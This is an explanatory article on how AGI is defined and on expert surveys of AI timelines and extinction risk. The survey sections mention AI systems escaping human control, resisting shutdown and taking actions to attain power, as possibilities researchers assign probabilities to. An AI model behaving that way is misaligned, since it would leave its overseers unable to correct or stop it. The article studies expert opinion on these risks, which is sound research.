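# Why some AI researchers openly expect artificial general intelligence, and the debate over its dangers

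## What "artificial general intelligence" and "societal-scale risk" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Ten years ago it was mostly a subject for speculation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, now describes it as a concrete goal that many of the largest AI organisations hope to reach within a decade. Some of the researchers working towards AGI also warn publicly that it could put whole societies at risk. Others think AGI is far away, harmless, or a muddled idea. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it is about what the terms mean.

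The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, is narrow. It plays Go better than nearly every person alive but can do nothing else. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is general by comparison. It can write a recipe, translate it into Portuguese, fix a computer program and explain a tax form, though early versions did many of these tasks badly. AGI requires skill across a broad range of tasks.

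### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The paper is mainly about the arms race that might follow if states learned to manufacture things molecule by molecule, and it treats AGI as another technology with much the same effect. By AGI, Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a person in practically any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

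That last ability worried Gubrud because people get tired, make mistakes and resist marching into senseless wars, which has always limited how fast a country can arm. Once machines run the factories and the command posts, that limit disappears. Rivals of roughly equal strength would then each have a reason to build up first and, in a crisis, to strike first. Gubrud also mentioned the argument that machines would inevitably escape human control, but he found a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself" even more frightening.

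The phrase "artificial general intelligence" reached computer scientists by another route. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel began to popularise it in 2001. Goertzel used it as the title of a 2007 book, at Legg's suggestion according to IBM. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term appealed to some researchers after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because they felt their colleagues were perfecting game-players and forgetting about broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else in the field, including people whose "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field advance.

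### Three ways to draw the line

Some definitions of AGI are based on paid work. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys also cover full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation.

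Even these labels are used inconsistently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the think tank RAND, gives HLMI an older meaning from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom: machines that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. The words "most" and "typical" make this a far easier target than a definition that uses "every" and "better".

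Defining AGI by the work it can do has the advantage that jobs and wages can be counted. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) identifies two drawbacks. First, some parts of intelligence have no clear price. Second, a machine that can do a job may never be given it, for legal or social reasons, so anyone who waits for the labour market to change could miss the arrival of AGI.

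Other people define AGI by cognitive ability, regardless of its economic value. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which nearly every person would fail, of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Legg sets a much lower bar for what he calls Minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In an interview covered by The Decoder, he reserved "full AGI" for the entire range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

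Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to define AGI by a numerical score. They used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They chose ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means that a system matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

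The totals don't show how uneven the results were. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice. The other nine scores would do little to convince someone who thinks a mind must be able to form lasting memories to be general. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave economics out on purpose, so a score of 100% would not imply that anyone will lose a job.

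Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, grade systems instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. They grade how well a system performs and whether it does so on a narrow set of tasks or a wide range of non-physical ones. Above the lowest grade, they compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a program that writes English with people who can write English.

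| Grade | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
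| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT only "Emerging AGI" because it wrote short essays at the Competent level but did most other things worse. They think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI. They did not settle which tasks to count, or how many, so two honest graders could still disagree about a system's level.

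Theory gives a reason to prefer grades. Genewein and colleagues draw on a measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. In principle, it is an agent's average score on every task a computer could set, with simpler tasks given more weight. This produces a continuous scale with no point marked "AGI", so someone has to choose the threshold.

### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much hangs on the pick. In September 2026, after its release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said: "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, complained in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. (Both also run companies that profit from such systems.)

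If breadth is the only test, Astra is AGI, and so were the leading language models of 2023. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that year that those models were already AGIs because a single model could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages, handle images as well as text and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth matters but argue that a system which writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet AGI. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from early 2026, argues more modestly for "minimum viable AGI", meaning models just general enough to deserve the label. One commenter objected that "general" only has meaning as the opposite of "narrow" and so allows no exceptions, a point on which much of the dispute depends.

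How well Astra handles unfamiliar tasks depends on a technical detail of the test set-up. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and his ARC-AGI tests are based on that definition. In ARC-AGI-3, a model enters an environment it has never seen, without instructions, and must work out the goal for itself. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

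AGI is near by Legg's standard, and he gave even odds of Minimal AGI by 2028. To meet that standard, a system must pass all the typical human cognitive tasks and then withstand months of attack by teams looking for weak points. A single excellent score is not enough. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores on the ten abilities only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra's total is unknown.

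If AGI means high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), it may be decades away. HLMI covers "every task", including physical work such as plumbing, and Astra has no hands. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as their median date for HLMI, but they answered three years before Astra existed.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) does this more methodically, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a performance-based definition but failed under graded levels, psychological testing and Chollet's skill-learning approach. It could not be judged under economic definitions without figures on how many workers the systems had replaced. A single author did all the scoring, and Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 would at least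 reopen the question of skill-learning. Still, people who agree on every fact about a system can disagree about whether it is AGI. Who chooses the definition can matter financially and legally, because a contract or a regulation may take effect when AGI "arrives".

Forecasters also give different dates because they have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when products and workplaces use it and when its effects show up in productivity or national security. When American factories switched to electricity, gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old lag may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no great effect on jobs before 2045 could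 both be right.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, Benjamin Todd defends the term by arguing that human level is a sensible place to draw the line. His reason is that AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that can do almost everything a person can do is more like an addition to the workforce and could take over scientific research, including research on AI. Todd also thought it a mistake to announce AGI too early, because if people are told it has arrived and life goes on much as before, they will conclude that it was never a big deal.

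### The vocabulary of risk

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They think progress is unlikely to stop at the human level, because people can copy a program along with everything it has learned, and can run it faster on better computers.

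Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. These problems are different because a badly aligned system may be only a nuisance while someone can still switch it off.

Societal-scale risk is the wider term and covers any risk of harm to whole societies or to humanity, such as pandemics or nuclear war. Loss of control could lead to such harm, and so could Gubrud's arms race, in which the machines may do exactly what their owners want. People in the field also use "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is useful in conversation, but the figures are poor data because two people who both say 10% may have different catastrophes and time periods in mind.

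None of these dangers requires AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends watching for three specific abilities rather than for AGI: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help. A system with any one of these could be a national security concern and still fall short of AGI because it cannot, for example, fold clothes or drive a car.

### Possible, near, dangerous

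In public arguments about AGI, people often conflate three claims: that it is possible, that it is near, and that it is dangerous. A person can accept one and reject another, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

The usual argument that artificial general intelligence is possible is that human brains already have general intelligence, so some arrangement of matter can produce it, and there is no obvious reason the matter has to be alive. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, rejects the premise. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. Different problems call for different abilities, and these can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. This is a serious objection to treating general intelligence as a single quantity that a machine might have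 more or less of. It is a weaker objection to HLMI or the DeepMind grades, which only require that one system do many different things, as one person does.

Forecasts of when AGI might arrive depend on trends in what AI systems can do, whether the forecaster expects those trends to last, and which definition of AGI the forecaster uses. Many people who think AGI is possible do not expect it soon.

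How dangerous AGI would be is a separate question from how soon it will arrive. Genewein and colleagues think AGI may come within a decade or less, but they allow that it could turn out to be a "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. In 1997, Gubrud thought AGI might be decades away and was alarmed all the same. Timing does affect how long people have to prepare for any danger. But Astra's large improvement on ARC-AGI-3, while a reason to expect AGI sooner, is hardly evidence either way on whether more capable systems will obey the people who run them, or on what governments would do with systems that did.

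## The largest survey series of AI researchers and what it found

The largest series of surveys of AI researchers began in 2016, a few years after a smaller survey that used the same vocabulary. For the smaller survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, emailed a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and they published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They avoided the term "artificial general intelligence", which might have tied the questionnaire to one camp. Instead they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they used in the older, looser sense that covers only most jobs.

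The survey went to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of those contacted, 170 people, or 31%, answered. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2040. But 72 of the 170 came from the AGI conferences, and the medians for the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. The mean was much later, at 2081, because the form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the average up.

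Müller and Bostrom also asked how high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would turn out for humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and another 13% to "on balance bad". The two more technical groups gave the worst outcome only 6% and 8%.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and famous critic of AI, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote. If many other sceptics also refused, the results would lean towards the views of believers. To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to respond, and three did. On the whole, these three did not expect HLMI any later than the other respondents, but the sample was too small to settle much.

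### Who took part

In 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, ran the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI with three collaborators (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). They wrote to researchers who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Grace and a changing group of colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full account of both later rounds and appeared in a journal in October 2025.

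The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 738 people (17%) took part. The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. The survey team collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 of those people (15%) responded.

Grace and colleagues tried to limit bias in who answered their survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied much more often, so the researchers offered everyone $50. To keep the survey to about 16 minutes, they showed each person a random selection of the questions. This is why only 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labour, although 95% of respondents reached the end.

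### From three answers to one curve

Each survey respondent gave three pairs of numbers, each a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues built the forecast from these pairs.

Half the respondents got the probabilities and supplied the years: how long until there is a 10% chance of HLMI, a 50% chance and a 90% chance? The other half got the years and supplied the probabilities: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (For most other milestones the last figure was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in the first survey, which they kept for consistency.)

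Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every year. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. They used the gamma distribution, a family of such curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the timescale. A computer searches for the pair of numbers that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities.

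Finally, they averaged the curves. For each year *t*, they added up everyone's probability and divided by the number of people:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Two invented respondents show how it works. Respondent A expects HLMI soon, with a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Respondent B gives 19, 60 and 140 years for the same probabilities. A gamma curve passes very close to all three points in both cases, and the curves give these values:

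| Years from now | Invented respondent A | Invented respondent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3% | 26% |
| 22 | 88% | 13% | 50% |
| 60 | Almost 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 108 | Almost 100% | 80% | 90% |

The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI within 22 years. Neither respondent believes that, and 22 years is well short of 35, the midpoint between their own 50% dates. A is nearly certain of HLMI by year 22, which raises the combined probability a lot, even though B has only begun to think it possible.

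Averaging the years directly would be worse, because some people answer "never". Grace and colleagues entered that answer in 2023 as 100 million years, so a single "never" would outweigh thousands of other answers. Tom Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that, among respondents asked to name the year by which full automation of labour had a 50% chance of happening, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000 years.

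Adamczewski also found that the gamma curves often misrepresent individual people. Each curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor by this standard. The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the fits with curves that match all three points, so the bad fits cast more doubt on individual curves than on the headline date.

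### The dates

In the 2023 survey, the average forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, conducted about fourteen months before. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date had moved by one year.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
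| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(The 2016 figure in the bottom row is 2136 elsewhere in the same paper.)

The change from 2022 to 2023 was probably real. Respondents from the original two conferences gave almost the same dates as those from the four added venues, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain it. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Both were sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

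The answers to the two versions of the question differ by a factor of two, and there is no good reason why they should. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally, and the 2047 estimate depends partly on that decision.

The average forecast of 2047 also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. When Adamczewski pooled the answers on HLMI and full automation, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of either by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. A margin of error around 2047 would be narrow because the sample is large, but it would only show how precisely the average is known.

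### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

In Grace's surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, while full automation of labour covers every occupation. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not it was adopted, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, in which being human is itself a qualification.

An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The predicted dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but respondents put them 69 years apart.

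The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curves did not create it. According to Adamczewski, the median answer among respondents asked for probabilities was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of full automation of labour within 50 years. The two questions went to random subsets of the same population, so differences between the respondents are also unlikely to explain the gap.

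The paper's January 2024 preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, offers several possible explanations. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or pictured employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instructions. Nobody has established which of these explanations matters most.

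Respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 24 years, but gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Taken together, they expected machines to outdo people at every task three years before machines could solve such a problem, which is itself a task people do. Many of them seem not to have thought through what "every task" includes.

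The gap matters because the wording of the question changed the forecasts more than the year between the surveys did, even though ChatGPT launched that year. Over that year, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moves the date 69 years later, from 2047 to 2116. People can therefore choose whichever date supports their case that AI researchers do or don't expect human-level machines soon.

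In practice, people usually quote the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

Adamczewski's solution is to treat the questions as two wordings of one and pool the answers, taking the median instead of the mean, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This stops people from choosing the number they like, but it doesn't show which answer respondents would stand by if they saw both questions side by side.

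### What researchers said about the risks

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey was also asked to assume that HLMI would exist one day and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. The mean was 9%, because some people gave much higher figures.

Later in the survey each person answered one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording made some difference:

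| Question in 2023 | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, supposing HLMI exists | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

This is where the often-quoted range of 38% to 51% comes from. The median in the third row, for extinction through loss of control, is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents may have found the danger more believable when the question included a cause. If so, the exact figures deserve little weight, though none of the four medians was below 5%.

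Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Many respondents were hopeful about AI and also thought there was a real chance of disaster, a combination that gets lost when people sort researchers into "doomers" and everyone else.

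Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their estimates of the danger did not rise. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

A larger share of respondents worried about more familiar harms. When asked about eleven scenarios over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

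Sceptics can also find support in the survey. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The median respondent rated only one of eleven traits that advanced AI systems might have by 2043 as less likely than not. That trait, taking actions to attain power, is central to the best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction.

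### The critics and the replies

After the preprint appeared in January 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several researchers objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace answered some of their objections in that article and many more in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do work. She suspected that those who reply are more junior, or keen to have their voices heard. She was right on the first point. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and estimated that authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. This imbalance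 made little difference to the results, however. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 citations or more, but only 48% of those who had spent twenty years or more in their current field.

Mitchell also complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Adding venues in 2023 barely changed the answers, but none of the new venues specialised in ethics, so this does little to address her complaint.

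A more worrying possibility is that people who fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about its future. AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers probably do take part more often. There are not many of them, though, since only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence on this question comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". They are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%.

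Dropping out can't explain the 5% median either. The median would still have been 5% if the least worried 5% of respondents had left before the end and the next 5% had skipped the extinction question. This calculation doesn't cover the 85% who never replied. For them there are only the indirect checks, which all suggest that any bias is modest. One known bias would even have made the survey's risk estimates lower and its dates later, because researchers who did their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave earlier dates and higher risks.

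Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. "Many of the questions are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective," he told Scientific American. He objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such questions could sound alarming. His criticism is fair for the question about long-run outcomes, but the three direct questions about extinction don't assume HLMI will be built, and their median answers were just as high or higher.

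Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing, and there is no way to know how many of them left in protest because they shared Dietterich's view. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents were asked about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Grace replied that it is worth having at least one survey on whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously. As van Erven says, a probability without a mechanism is little help in preventing a disaster, but it does show whether concern is confined to a fringe.

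Other critics questioned the funding AI Impacts has received from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce bias. The anonymised data are public, which is a better safeguard than anyone's assurances, and Adamczewski used them to critique the analysis in detail.

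AI Impacts acknowledges a weakness that headlines left out, which is that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The questions also cover permanent disempowerment and other "extremely bad" outcomes, and some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind, so "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" misquotes the result.

### How good are researchers at forecasting?

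Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done anything like a careful risk analysis, and Grace and colleagues agree that experts in a subject are often poor at predicting it. The survey allows a partial check on respondents' accuracy because it included predictions about narrow tasks as well as HLMI.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), by Patrick Levermore, assessed 32 of these tasks, such as writing simple programs or playing particular computer games. Levermore estimated that the researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected about nine to be feasible by early 2023, and he judged that ten were. He also calculated the researchers' Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. They scored 0.19, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They would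 have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 50% longer.

That score is respectable but not outstanding. A forecaster who knew in advance that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, and gave every task the same 31% chance, would have scored 0.21. Levermore had to use his own judgement about which tasks counted as done, and he warns that forecasting skill over six years may not carry over to questions about the middle of the century. The answers about extinction can't be scored this way, because there is no series of past cases to check them against.

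### A reading from October 2023

The latest published figures in the series are now more than three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its results do not appear to have been published. In July 2025 a forum user asked for newer results in a post titled *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that they should be out soon. The AI Impacts FAQ still listed them as "coming soon" that October.

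Some of the 2023 forecasts already look slow. Respondents gave AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems within 27. In September 2026, more than two decades before that second date, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). However, the survey question ruled out further human input, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's own unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The same researchers would probably now give an earlier year for HLMI, but it is hard to say how much earlier, because HLMI requires robotics as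 well as writing and coding. Levermore found that AI had beaten the 2016 forecasts in writing and coding but lagged behind them in robotics.

Opinions on the pace of development may have shifted too. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so some of the increase in support for slowing down may come from the wording.

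## Other surveys and why their answers differ

Grace and colleagues ask AI researchers to predict dates and estimate the probability of disasters. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London (UCL), think this treats researchers as oracles and hides how unsure they are. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked mainly for opinions instead, and included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of those who answered it named an existential risk, such as human extinction. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 authors, the median researcher gave extinction or something similarly bad a 5% chance.

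Other surveys have produced risk estimates of 2%, 10% and 25%, and dates for AGI as early as 2033. Most of the variation comes from who answered, whether they were asked to name a concern or estimate a probability, and how the questions were worded.

### One worry or a probability

The UCL team identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a large online repository since 2020. In June and July 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, offering no payment. About 7.6% started the survey, and the final analysis covers 4,260 people, roughly 4% of those invited. More than three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations, so people at AI companies are a small part of the sample.

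The free-text box received 3,718 answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading them and sorting each by hand into up to three categories. The most common categories were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), while existential risk ranked sixteenth.

That ranking depends partly on how the team divided the categories. Worries about keeping AI aligned or under control were counted separately, at 4% of answers, as was human disempowerment, at 1%. Combined with existential risk, they would cover up to 8% of answers and rank fourth. Karanam accepts that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", largely for this reason. But merging categories would also raise the total for misuse, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned misuse or overuse of some kind.

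The 3% and 5% figures can both be right. Suppose every AI researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity and a 90% chance that it fills the next election with fake videos. Grace and colleagues would record a median of 5% for extinction, but the UCL team might well record 0%, because everyone would write down the fake videos. Something similar happened in the 2023 survey, where 86% of respondents were seriously concerned about false information.

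A 5% chance of killing eight billion people works out at 400 million expected deaths, so researchers who took the figure at face value might be expected to put this danger first. Perhaps many don't because they think it is too distant to worry about, or that they can't do anything about it. Or perhaps they give the 5% figure only when asked, and don't think about it much otherwise. The UCL answers are some evidence for that last possibility, though the two surveys had different participants.

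O’Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology. Their data support this as a description of what researchers have on their minds. The data don't show that researchers think extinction is very unlikely, because O’Donovan and colleagues didn't ask how likely it was. The respondents were positive overall. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a government survey. But people can view AI favourably and still take its dangers seriously. O’Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

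### Dates for AGI

The UCL team also asked whether AGI "is inevitable". Of those who responded, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The team did not define AGI. As Tech Brew (2025) pointed out, they did not mention a timeline either, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2300 could give the same answer.

Nor does "inevitable" imply much faith in today's methods. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found that only 27% thought existing approaches to machine learning could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. (Members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were similarly doubtful about scaling up current approaches.)

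In the UCL survey, 5% of people who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. They were also much more likely to want AI development to go as fast as possible. Those who doubted that AGI was inevitable were more likely to name hype, at 10% compared with 2%. These differences are another reason to treat whether people expect AGI and whether they fear it as separate questions.

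The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in 2025, provides forecasts with actual dates. Each month the institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records of prediction. Because the institute can ask the same people the same question again later, it can tell whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded.

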